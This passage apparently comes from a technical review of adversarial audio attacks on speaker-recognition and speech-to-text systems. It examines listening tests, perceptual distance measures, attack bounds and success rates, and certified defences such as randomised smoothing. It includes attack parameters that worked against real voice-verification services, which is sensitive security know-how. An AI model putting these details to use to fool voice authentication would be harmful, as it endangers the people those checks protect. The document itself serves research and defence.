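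NISQA's coefficient is lower over all clips than within any single family. This can happen when a measure scores the families on different scales. Suppose a quality model gives three noisy clips scores of 1, 2 and 3, and gives three pitch-shifted clips higher scores of 4, 5 and 6 because they contain no noise. Listeners who judge the speaker give the noisy clips 5, 6 and 7 and the pitch-shifted clips 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's coefficient is 1 within each family but −0.54 over all six clips.

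NISQA predicts sound quality, while the students judged who was speaking, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Its good result with noise may also overstate how well it works. The original recordings and the noisy speech came from the collection published with NISQA, so its developers may have trained it on similar or even identical clips.

### Testing a score on its own training clips

The 0.92 for the speech-regression score is hard to compare with the other results because it comes from a random forest that Duan and colleagues trained on their own speech samples. They don't mention setting aside any clips for testing when they describe the comparison.

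A random forest can do very well on its training clips without having learned anything useful. Each tree learns from a random draw of the clips, with repeats, and any given clip appears in about 63% of the draws. If a tree keeps splitting until every clip has its own branch, it returns that clip's exact rating. The forest's prediction is then about 0.63 times the right answer plus 0.37 times an average of other clips' ratings. Even if the ratings were random numbers, the predictions would correlate with them at

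0.63 / √(0.63² + 0.37²) = 0.86

or more. This is Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the reported value for the speech-regression score is 0.93. Shallower trees would fit less closely. The norms have no such advantage, because nobody fitted them to the ratings. If there were no separate test clips, the table does not show that the score would beat a norm on new recordings.

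A later test partly fills this gap. Duan and colleagues recruited 45 new students to rate recordings from three attacks by the same procedure. For source and target speakers of the same gender, the averages were:

| Attack | Predicted by the score | Rated by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted environmental sounds | 4.77 | 5.39 |
| SMACK | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| QFA2SR | 2.75 | 3.62 |

The score ranked the three attacks in the same order as listeners did, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Its predicted ratings were also lower than listeners' ratings for all three. That is mildly reassuring, because the environmental-sound attack used this score in its loss. If the optimiser had exploited errors in the score, listeners would probably have rated those recordings lower than predicted. Averages for whole attacks don't show how well the score ranks individual clips.

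### Do listeners still hear the same speaker?

In the listening tests for FakeBob, Chen and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants heard 27 pairs of recordings and said whether the same speaker had produced both. Nine pairs came from the same speaker, nine from different speakers, and nine from the same speaker with a perturbation added to one recording. Chen and colleagues discarded 11 questionnaires that failed attention checks, which left 161.

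Listeners answered "same" for 54.6% of the perturbed pairs and 53.7% of the unaltered pairs, and "different" for 86.5% of the pairs with two speakers. On average, then, the perturbation did not make the source speaker sound like someone else. But listeners were poor at recognising unfamiliar voices even without a perturbation, so they could easily have missed a moderate change in the voice.

The average also combines two kinds of recording. Three of the perturbed recordings no longer deceived the system after playback through a loudspeaker, and listeners answered "same" for 64.9% of those pairs. The other six still deceived it, and listeners answered "different" for 54.0% of those pairs, compared with 42.2% for unaltered pairs. These figures do not quite fit the overall average, because if 54.0% answered "different", at most 46.0% answered "same", and the average would be at most 52.3%. Despite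 this discrepancy, the stronger perturbations seem to have affected how the speaker sounded.

The FakeBob figure is the share of "same" answers, and its baseline is the 53.7% for unaltered pairs. Chen and colleagues call it very close to the 54% in the ABX test by Kreuk and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because the ABX figure is the share of correct answers, for which guessing would give 50%.

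In AS2T, Chen and colleagues again asked listeners about the speaker, this time to show that PESQ agrees with human perception. They used perturbations at bounds of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. A question about noise would have been a more direct test because PESQ measures sound quality. A loud hiss can lower PESQ a great deal while the speaker remains easy to recognise.

### Do they hear noise?

In a second FakeBob test, 108 other participants judged whether single recordings sounded clean or noisy. They heard noise in 10.7% of cases for unaltered recordings, 20.2% for 12 recordings made with ε = 0.002 that stopped working after playback, and 84.8% for three recordings made with ε = 0.1 that still worked after playback. An attack through the air can thus leave the speaker fairly recognisable and still usually sound noisy to listeners.

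Studies of speech-to-text attacks had already found a similar split, in which listeners recognised the original words but noticed noise. In *SirenAttack* (2019), 200 native English speakers listened to recordings of short commands. They recognised the original word in 92.0% of perturbed recordings and 93.5% of unaltered ones, and never heard the attacker's word. But 38.5% of the listeners found the perturbed recordings a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy.

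In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the recording, and none heard the hidden phrase. Even with a list of possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one.

### One set of recordings, three questions

Qin and colleagues asked listeners three kinds of question about the same kinds of recording, so their results show how much the answers depend on the question. They recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones and let them replay the recordings. Each person answered only one kind of question, for each of 20 sets of recordings. Some of the perturbations stayed mostly below the masking threshold, and others came from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

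| Question and answer counted | Unaltered | Masked | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? ("yes") | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which one is the original? (correct) | 50% by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are the two identical? ("no") | 15% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners also call some unaltered recordings "noisy" or "different", so the raw percentages overstate how often people heard the perturbation. The correction used earlier for success rates, (r − b)/(1 − b), also applies here if people who don't hear a perturbation answer as they would for an unaltered recording. For the masked recordings, it gives 5% for the question about noise, 11% for the question about identity and 32% for choosing the original. Someone who has to choose between two recordings can use an impression too faint to make them call the recordings different.

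These perturbations reached the speech-to-text system directly as files. Qin and colleagues also made perturbations that survive simulated room echo, and these were much easier to hear. Listeners heard noise in 6% of cases for clean audio, 83% when the attack used the masking threshold, and 100% when it did not. Using the threshold lowered the attack's success rate in simulated rooms from 63% to 50%.

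In the earlier test, listeners called the clean audio "noisy" in 19% of their answers. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy examples made the clean ones sound cleaner by comparison. A share of "noisy" answers therefore means little unless compared with the share for unaltered recordings in the same test.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) used a more detailed masking model that distinguishes tones from noise, and applied it from the start of the search instead of in a second stage. In this paper's listening test, too, the masking attack did better than one that penalised the L2 norm, but the speech-to-text system transcribed the audio as the attacker's sentence with more errors.

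### Quality ratings against a hidden original

Eisenhofer and colleagues wanted attackers' perturbations to be audible. Their defence, Dompteur, removes sounds below the masking threshold before they reach the speech-to-text system, so that attackers can't hide anything there. To test it, they asked 355 online participants to rate the quality of recordings from 0 to 100. Each of the six sets contained the unlabelled original, a deliberately degraded version, one attack on the undefended system and three attacks on Dompteur, each with the defence set to a different strength.

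Which version people heard accounted for 76.5% of the variation in their ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the defence forces perturbations into the audible range. The 76.5% figure alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the degraded version had at least 6 dB more noise than any attack and would produce a difference in ratings even if the attacks all sounded alike. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not tell the degraded version from the original, so the remaining participants may be more attentive than ordinary listeners.

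### Ratings of perturbed music

The largest of these studies, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, used music. Its 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, listened on their own headphones. The researchers altered each ten-second clip in six ways: two kinds of broadband noise, noise in one frequency band, a pitch shift, a change of speed, and compression of the loudness range.

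At least five people rated each of 18,000 pairs for similarity. In 45,000 further comparisons, a listener heard the original and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times listeners chose it.

Existing measures correlated poorly with the ratings, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for a distance between features from MERT, a network trained on music. Correlations with the preference scores were also low, at 0.26 for SNR and 0.44 for the MERT distance. Three models developed for speech reached only 0.21 to 0.27.

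The preference scores may make all the measures look worse than they are. A version that wins all five of its comparisons gets the highest score even if all six versions of that clip are badly distorted. If the correlation is computed over all clips together, a measure that correctly gives that version a large distance will correlate less well with the scores.

The researchers also trained their own model, which reached 0.65 on the 20% of the data they had set aside for testing. This is more convincing than a result on training clips. But during training the model also received the settings used to make each perturbation, and a defender would not know these for an attacker's recording.

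The altered clips were again simulated rather than produced by attacks on a system. Music also differs from speech, because a song raised by two semitones is still recognisably the same song, while the same shift in speech can change who seems to be talking. We therefore can't use this result to choose a distance for voices. It is consistent with the speech ratings, though, in that SNR is a poor guide when the changes are of different kinds.

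### Listeners, headphones and the original

The number of participants says little about a test's precision if they all hear the same few recordings. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Question | Listeners | Altered recordings | Original for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | same speaker | 30 | 90 | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | same speaker | 161 | 9 | no, another recording of the speaker |
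| Chen and colleagues | noise | 108 | 15 | no |
| Qin and colleagues | noise, original, identity | 80 in all | 100 of each kind | for two of the three questions |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | quality | 355 | 24, plus 6 degraded | yes |
| *Training a Perceptual Model* | similarity of music | 200 | 18,000 | yes |

FakeBob's 84.8% for noise comes from 108 people but only three recordings. Another hundred participants would make the figure more precise for those recordings, but it might still be quite different for three other recordings. The choice of participants matters too. Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends, who may know what an adversarial perturbation sounds like.

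Eisenhofer and colleagues let participants use either headphones or loudspeakers. Headphone users gave slightly higher quality ratings, although one would expect headphones to reveal more. Taking the device into account explained only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more of the variation. But most of the perturbations were loud, so the result is weak evidence about a faint hiss, where headphones would probably matter more.

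A test is stricter when listeners can compare a recording with the original, but real victims of an attack rarely have the original. Qin and colleagues therefore consider the question about noise in a single recording the most realistic of their three. However, their participants knew they had to listen for something, and they became about 3% better at telling perturbed from clean audio in the second half of the test. Someone who overhears a recording at home has no such practice and may be paying attention to something else.

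### Can a norm stand in for hearing?

Critics of norms can point to the ratings by Duan and colleagues, where no norm correlated with them more strongly than −0.46 over all clips. If an attacker may choose between hiss, birdsong and a change of pitch, a bound on the norm is very little help in predicting which recording will sound most like the original speaker. A proof that covers every perturbation within that bound would still leave out many changes that listeners accept.

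One defense of norms is that most published attacks add noise, and for noise the norms ranked the clips very well. A paper that compares two such attacks on recordings of similar loudness can reasonably use a norm to estimate which one people will notice more, but only if the noise has a similar shape. When Wang and colleagues moved an added perturbation below the masking threshold, its energy went up, so the norm rated the new version as farther from the original, but most listeners found it closer.

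A good ranking also does not show the level at which people start to hear a perturbation. The coefficient of −0.93 would be the same whether people noticed all of the noisy clips or none. A claim that a perturbation is inaudible at ε = 0.002 needs a listening test at that bound. In FakeBob's test, people heard noise in the adversarial recordings about twice as often as in unaltered ones.

Whether a distance agrees with listeners' reports doesn't matter for some attacks, because nobody is listening. Chen and colleagues describe cases where the victim is out of earshot or distracted by other sounds. A caller who attacks a bank's automatic voice check may not have to deceive any human at all. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that the size of a real attacker's perturbation cannot be limited at all, since the attacker can always replace the whole recording with the desired command. In speaker recognition,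 the attacker would do the equivalent by playing the victim's own voice.

A loud perturbation can make an attack fail even when no human is listening. Chen and colleagues submitted 200 perturbed recordings with ε = 0.05 to Microsoft Azure's verification service, which returned a "too noisy" error for 190 of them. Those 190 had an average SNR of 8.8 dB. The ten that the service evaluated averaged 11.5 dB, and it accepted one of them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service measures noise before it compares voices, and such a check depends on signal levels rather than on what a person would hear.

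## How is the bound chosen, and what can be proved inside it?

Most attacks on speaker recognition limit the largest change to any sample, so their bounds can be put on one scale. The table gives ε on the fractional scale and in steps of 16-bit audio.

| Attack | ε | 16-bit steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, full access | 0.001 | 33 | accuracy falls to nearly zero |
| FakeBob, scores only | 0.002 | 66 | 99%, or 100% on x-vectors |
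| AS2T, full access, five steps | 0.002 | 66 | at least 99.9% with the best loss |
| Repeated sign steps in the FoolHD tests | 0.004 | 131 | 100%, untargeted |
| Zhang and colleagues, universal | 0.03 | 983 | 96.4–98.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.05 | 1,638 | – |
| FakeBob, carried over to Microsoft Azure | 0.05 | 1,638 | 26% |
| FakeBob, carried over to Microsoft Azure | 0.1 | 3,277 | 34% |

The row for Duan and colleagues has no success rate because the rates for their final attack are for a different limit, which caps a sum of weights at 0.08.

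The largest bound is a hundred times the smallest, mainly because the attackers had different levels of access to the systems they attacked. An attacker who can compute or estimate gradients on the attacked system needs only a very small bound, while one who has to transfer a recording to an unknown system needs a far larger bound and gains little from each increase. When Chen and colleagues doubled ε from 0.05 to 0.1 against Azure, the success rate rose by eight percentage points while the SNR fell from 6.8 to 2.2 dB.

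Attacks played through a loudspeaker also need a larger bound. Chen and colleagues used the same settings as for their transfer attacks, including ε = 0.05, and deceived an open-set i-vector system every time from up to one metre away. Success fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight, where the system also rejected 32% of genuine users.

Papers on speech-to-text systems often state their bounds in 16-bit steps. Dividing by 32,768 converts these to a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the lowest possible SNR for speech with an RMS of 0.05, as in the three-second example.

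| 16-bit steps | ε | Lowest SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0031 | 24 dB |
| 400 | 0.0122 | 12 dB |
| 500 | 0.0153 | 10 dB |

A bound of 100 steps is thus about one and a half times FakeBob's 0.002, although the number looks 50,000 times larger.

### Success against ε

Chen and colleagues tried seven bounds on closed-set identification before they settled on 0.002. Each iteration costs the attacker 50 queries.

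| ε | i-vector: success | SNR | Iterations | GMM: success | SNR | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 12.0 dB | 18 | 100% | 16.7 dB | 18 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 16.2 dB | 23 | 100% | 19.1 dB | 16 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 21.8 dB | 44 | 100% | 22.3 dB | 19 |
| 0.004 | 100% | 23.8 dB | 56 | 100% | 24.0 dB | 21 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 26.3 dB | 76 | 100% | 26.1 dB | 27 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 30.2 dB | 124 | 99% | 29.3 dB | 40 |
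| 0.001 | 41% | 36.4 dB | 276 | 87% | 35.7 dB | 106 |

The attack success rate stays flat as the bound shrinks to 0.002 and then drops, steeply for the i-vector system. Chen and colleagues chose 0.002 because it gave the highest SNR with almost no loss of success, while at 0.001 too many attacks failed and the attacks took too long. Jati and colleagues also used the SNR to choose their bound. Neither team set the bound by listening, and Chen and colleagues ran FakeBob's listening test after they had chosen it.

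Chen and colleagues also describe the perturbation at a bound of 0.002 as less than 0.071% of the speech. That is a ratio of energies that follows from their average SNR of 31.5 dB in open-set identification. In amplitude, the perturbation is about 2.7% of the speech.

The changes in the top row are smaller than the bound of 0.05. FakeBob moves a sample by at most 0.001 per iteration and stops once it succeeds, so in 18 iterations no sample can move by more than 0.018. The SNR is consistent with this. If an attack used its whole bound, a fivefold increase in ε would lower the SNR by 14 dB, but between 0.01 and 0.05 it falls by only 4.2 dB on the i-vector system and 2.4 dB on the GMM system. Between 0.001 and 0.002, where the attack needs the whole bound, the SNR falls by a little over 6 dB, as expected from doubling ε.

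The bottom row is also uncertain, because FakeBob only estimates its gradients and stops after 1,000 iterations. Some of its failures at 0.001 may therefore come from the limited search rather than the bound. Joshi and colleagues, who had full access to the x-vector systems they attacked, needed no larger bound. The true success rate against the i-vector system at 0.001 is at least 41%, but nobody knows how much higher it is.

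Making the threshold θ stricter did little to stop the FakeBob attack. At the thresholds used in the main experiment, the systems accepted roughly one stranger in ten. At the stricter equal-error threshold, the attack still succeeded in 99% of attempts, though against the open-set i-vector system it took 125 iterations on average instead of 86.

### Why a failed attack is not enough

A defender wants to know that no perturbation within ε works, but testing known attacks cannot prove this. Chen and colleagues found as much with a median filter, which replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours. The filter cut the untargeted success rate of finished FakeBob recordings from 99% to nearly zero if the attacker had not built in extra confidence, but the system then rejected at least 35% of genuine users. When FakeBob attacked the filtered system directly, its success rate reached 90%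 within 250 iterations.

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. It replaces the system f by a new system g, which adds random noise to the recording many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label k for which P(f(x + η) = k) is highest

The noise η is Gaussian, with an independent random number for every sample. Suppose the most common label has probability p above 1/2. Then g gives the same label to every recording within an L2 distance of

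R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

- R is the certified radius.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is also its typical size per sample.
- p is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label. In practice it is a cautious estimate from below.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

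With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0233.

The formula comes from asking how badly a shift could hurt. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Some region of the space of recordings gets the label, and it contains a share p of the original cloud. Nothing else about the region is known, so the proof assumes the worst shape. Among all regions that contain a share p, a half-space loses the most when the cloud moves, if its flat boundary is at right angles to δ and the cloud moves towards it. The centre of the original cloud lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) inside that boundary. After a shift of length r, the label's probability is still at least

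Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.01 leaves a share of at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a shift of 0.0233, and the proof doesn't cover larger shifts. A real region will usually lose less than a half-space would, so the label may well stay the same under much larger shifts.

R is therefore a lower limit on the minimum distance d* for g, just as a successful attack gives an upper limit. It holds for every target label, every attack algorithm, known or not, and every smaller search space Ω. But it applies only to g, so an attacker may still find a perturbation shorter than R that deceives f, the original system without added noise.

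When there are many speakers, a second probability helps. If p₁ and p₂ bound the two most common labels, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ, while the simpler formula gives only 0.25σ because it assigns the entire remaining 40% to one rival.

### The ceiling set by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 copies per recording and allowed a 0.001 chance that the estimate of p was too high. They certified two classifiers, one for spoken keywords (one-second clips, 12 classes) and one for environmental sounds (five-second clips).

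| σ | Median radius, both datasets | Keywords: certified accuracy | Keywords: median SNR | Sounds: certified accuracy | Sounds: median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

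Certified accuracy here is the share of clips that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero. The SNR compares the clip with a perturbation whose norm equals that radius, so a lower SNR means a stronger guarantee.

Every median radius in the table is 3.1986 times σ, give or take rounding. This is the largest value the sampling can produce. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, p could still be slightly below 1. The cautious estimate is the value at which 10,000 agreements in a row would happen with probability 0.001:

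p^10,000 = 0.001, so p = 0.99931 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 3.1986

The median clip kept its label in all 10,000 noisy copies, so its true radius may be larger than the certified one. Testing a million copies would take a hundred times the computation and raise the ceiling on the certified radius by only 2.7 dB, to about 4.35σ.

Adding more noise enlarges the certified radius with little loss of accuracy, as long as the classifier still works well on noisy audio. In Park and colleagues' keyword experiments, the radius grew eightfold from the smallest σ to the largest, while certified accuracy hardly changed. They stopped at σ = 0.02, so their keyword classifier could have had a better certificate than 66 dB.

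### What the radius measures

At σ = 0.0025, the same raw radius of 0.007996 corresponds to 83.98 dB on the keywords and 90.97 dB on the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to different waveform energies and argue that a raw radius means little without the energy of the signal. The energies differ because the clips differ in length. The figures imply an RMS of about 1 on both datasets, which fits the paper's statement that it normalised the RMS of all clips, but the environmental sound clips are five times as long and so have five times the energy. This accounts for the whole gap, since 10 · log₁₀(5) is 6.99 dB, and the gap is therefore not evidence that either classifier was more robust.

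The RMS of 1 also matters when comparing radii between papers. Speech in an ordinary sound file has a much lower RMS, such as the 0.05 in the example. At 0.05, the same raw radius is 26 dB larger relative to the signal.

If the software adds noise to the spectral features instead of the waveform, the certificate covers a ball of changed features, so the certified percentages for the two methods don't describe the same guarantee. Feature smoothing looks better on environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, where it certified 68.42% of the clips and waveform smoothing certified 65.53%. On keywords it was slightly worse, with 91.59% against 92.10%.

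A feature certificate may not cover even a faint sound added during a pause in speech. Suppose a feature is the natural logarithm of the energy in one frequency band, and a perturbation raises the band's amplitude from 0.0001 to 0.001. The waveform hardly changes, but the feature rises by ln(100), or about 4.6. With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 copies, a feature certificate can cover a change of at most 0.064, which is far smaller.

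Processing the audio after adding the noise also changes the certified system. Many programs clip samples to the range from −1 to 1 or rescale the recording. The proof still holds, but for the classifier and the clipping combined. Park and colleagues compared the classifier's input with the clean recording. On keywords, clipping made the difference 272 times as large as the added noise, and certified accuracy fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. On environmental sounds, the difference was 231 times as large as the noise, and certified accuracy fell from 68.70% to 53.70%.

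These factors are large mostly because of the scale of the audio. A clip with an RMS of 1 has many samples far outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping cuts into the clean signal. With the noise level divided out, the part that clipping removed from the keyword clips had about 68% of the norm of the signal. The example speech peaks at 0.5, so clipping it after such faint noise would change nothing.

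The paper also reports a factor of about 351 for peak normalisation, which is hard to reconcile with its formula. That formula restores the peak of the clean clip, and faint noise barely changes that peak. The figure would fit software that instead scaled every clip to a peak of 1.

### Certificates for speaker recognition

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, say that theirs is the first provable guarantee for speaker recognition that they know of. They smooth the speaker vector instead of the label. The new system averages the vectors of many noisy copies and names the enrolled speaker whose stored vector is closest to the average g(x). If c₁ is the closest stored vector and c₂ the second closest, they compute

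φ = ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2 · ‖c₁ − c₂‖₂) + 1/2

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The value φ is 1/2 when the two speakers are equally close and grows as the average leans towards the first. It then takes the place of p, so R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ).

Suppose c₁ is (1, 0), c₂ is (0, 1) and the average is (0.8, 0.2). Then φ is 0.6/2.83 + 0.5, or 0.71, and with σ = 0.01 the radius is 0.0056. Even if the average matched c₁ exactly, φ would be only 0.85 and the radius 0.0105. If the two speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.5, a perfect match would give a radius of only 0.0067. Ordinary smoothing of labels can give a radius of 0.032 with the same noise and 10,000 copies. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing class probabilities gives larger radii, but it needs a classifier with a fixed list of speakers, while their method needs only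 the vectors stored at enrolment.

The standard test enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested on three-second recordings of 118 speakers. It used σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. The unsmoothed accuracy was 95.0% with ECAPA-TDNN and 88.3% with a second network, Pyannote. Certified accuracy, the share of recordings that are correctly identified and certified beyond a given radius, appears only in plots. At σ = 0.01, the curves extend to radii between about 0.003 and 0.006. In the plots that compare several noise levels, they extend to 0.010 for Pyannote and 0.015 for ECAPA-TDNN.

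The certified radii are tiny. Changing every sample of a three-second recording by one step of 16-bit audio produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.0067, so a certified radius of 0.004 corresponds to an average change of 0.6 steps per sample.

The guarantee also has conditions:

- It covers additive perturbations limited in L2, so a change of pitch or a newly synthesised voice falls outside it.
- It covers one recording at a time. Another recording of the same person needs its own certificate.
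- It needs two stored vectors to compare. Korzh and colleagues say it can extend to open-set tasks but not directly to speaker verification, which has only one.
- Certification took about 30 seconds with Pyannote and 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN, presumably per recording.

The method computes an interval for the distance to each enrolled speaker and another for φ, each with a failure level of α = 0.001. According to the paper's formula, the chance that at least one interval fails is 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which is 67% for K = 1,118 speakers. The real failure rate is probably far lower because the intervals are very conservative, but with these settings the proof does not give the 99.9% confidence that α suggests.

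Setting α to about one in a million fixes this by reducing the total to 0.1%. With 100,000 copies, the safety margin subtracted from φ grows only from 0.006 to 0.009, though the software would certify somewhat fewer recordings. Korzh and colleagues found that α had little effect on their results.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

SNR allows a rough comparison.

| Perturbation | SNR |
|---|---|
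| Every sample changed by ε = 0.002, example speech | 28 dB |
| Median certificate for keywords, σ = 0.02 | 66 dB |
| Median certificate for keywords, σ = 0.0025 | 84 dB |
| Radii of 0.006 and 0.003 for speaker recognition, example speech | 65 and 71 dB |

FakeBob's bound allows hiss 38 to 56 dB louder than the keyword certificates cover, or 79 to 630 times the amplitude. This gap does not show that keyword classifiers fail between these levels. The certificates are for a smoothed classifier trained with noise, while FakeBob attacked undefended systems on a harder task. The certificates are also the largest that the sampling allows, as the ratio of 3.1986 shows.

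Attacks can also succeed with perturbations much quieter than those at 28 dB. The L2 attack of Jati and colleagues fully succeeded against an undefended system at about 75 dB. If anyone had proved a 66 dB certificate for that system, it would have ruled out the attack. A smoothed system could therefore protect against the quietest known attacks but not against a faint hiss.

Certificates and attacks are most fairly compared on the same task. Korzh and colleagues also attacked their Pyannote system and its smoothed version with projected gradient descent, and found both much more robust than the certificates guarantee. Their plots for this attack extend to an L2 distance of 1.0, hundreds of times the certified radii. They caution that stronger attacks exist and might lower the measured robustness towards the certified level. Until someone runs those attacks, the true minimum adversarial distance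 could be almost anywhere between the certified and measured values.

Closing the gap just by adding more noise looks hopeless for the L∞ bounds in use. Covering every perturbation within ε = 0.002 on three seconds of speech requires an L2 radius of 0.438. The radius can be at most 3.2σ, so σ would have to be at least 0.137, almost three times the RMS of the speech. The system would then have to recognise the speaker at an SNR of −9 dB in practically every noisy copy. The required σ also grows with the square root of the recording's length. Korzh and colleagues cite earlier work on the limits of smoothing and say that an L∞ guarantee independent of length appears unattainable.

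### Guarantees against random changes

A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of an error when the change is random, but doesn't cover the worst case. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, apply this to a detector that distinguishes genuine from synthetic speech.

In the example with 16,000 equal weights, suppose every sample moves up or down at random by the smallest amount that can succeed. Only one of the 2^16,000 possible patterns succeeds. A probabilistic guarantee that the risk is practically zero would therefore be true, even though an attacker with access to the system succeeds every time.

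In return, the method can handle changes that have no useful norm, such as echo or a shift in pitch. Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to the right class after a random change. An error means that Z falls below 1/2, and Chernoff's inequality limits how often this happens:

P(Z < 1/2) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) · e^(−t/2) for every t below 0

E stands for the average over all random changes. If Z were always 0.9, setting t to −50 would give e^(−20), or about two in a billion. The software estimates the average from several batches of altered recordings and divides the highest batch result by a safety factor such as 0.9. The result can still be too low by chance, so a recording counts as certified only if the calculated probability of this is small enough. The total allowed is one in a million in most tests.

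Kushnir and colleagues tested 300 recordings. The table gives the share for which they could certify an error probability below 1%.

| Random change | Certified |
|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Volume up or down by as much as 10 dB | 98.7% |
| Pitch up or down by as much as 6 semitones | 61.3% |
| Background noise at an SNR of 15 to 30 dB | 37–39% |
| Room echo | 8.7% |

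The low figures for noise and echo may reflect a cautious estimate rather than a weak detector. For noise, the test used 6,000 altered versions of each recording instead of 20,000, and for both noise and echo the average chance of an unreliable bound was far above the permitted level. Kushnir and colleagues say that a cautious estimate can be hard to tell from real weakness.

They also certified the detector against speech generators, drawing sentences at random instead of distortions. The bound on the share of synthetic recordings that pass as genuine was 13.5% for the generator Vosk and 52.4% for CosyVoice. Further training on a tenth of each generator's output lowered these bounds to 6.9% and 26.6% on the remaining nine tenths. Even the lower bounds do not limit the success of an attacker who can generate many recordings and submit only the most convincing one, because that recording is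 not drawn at random.
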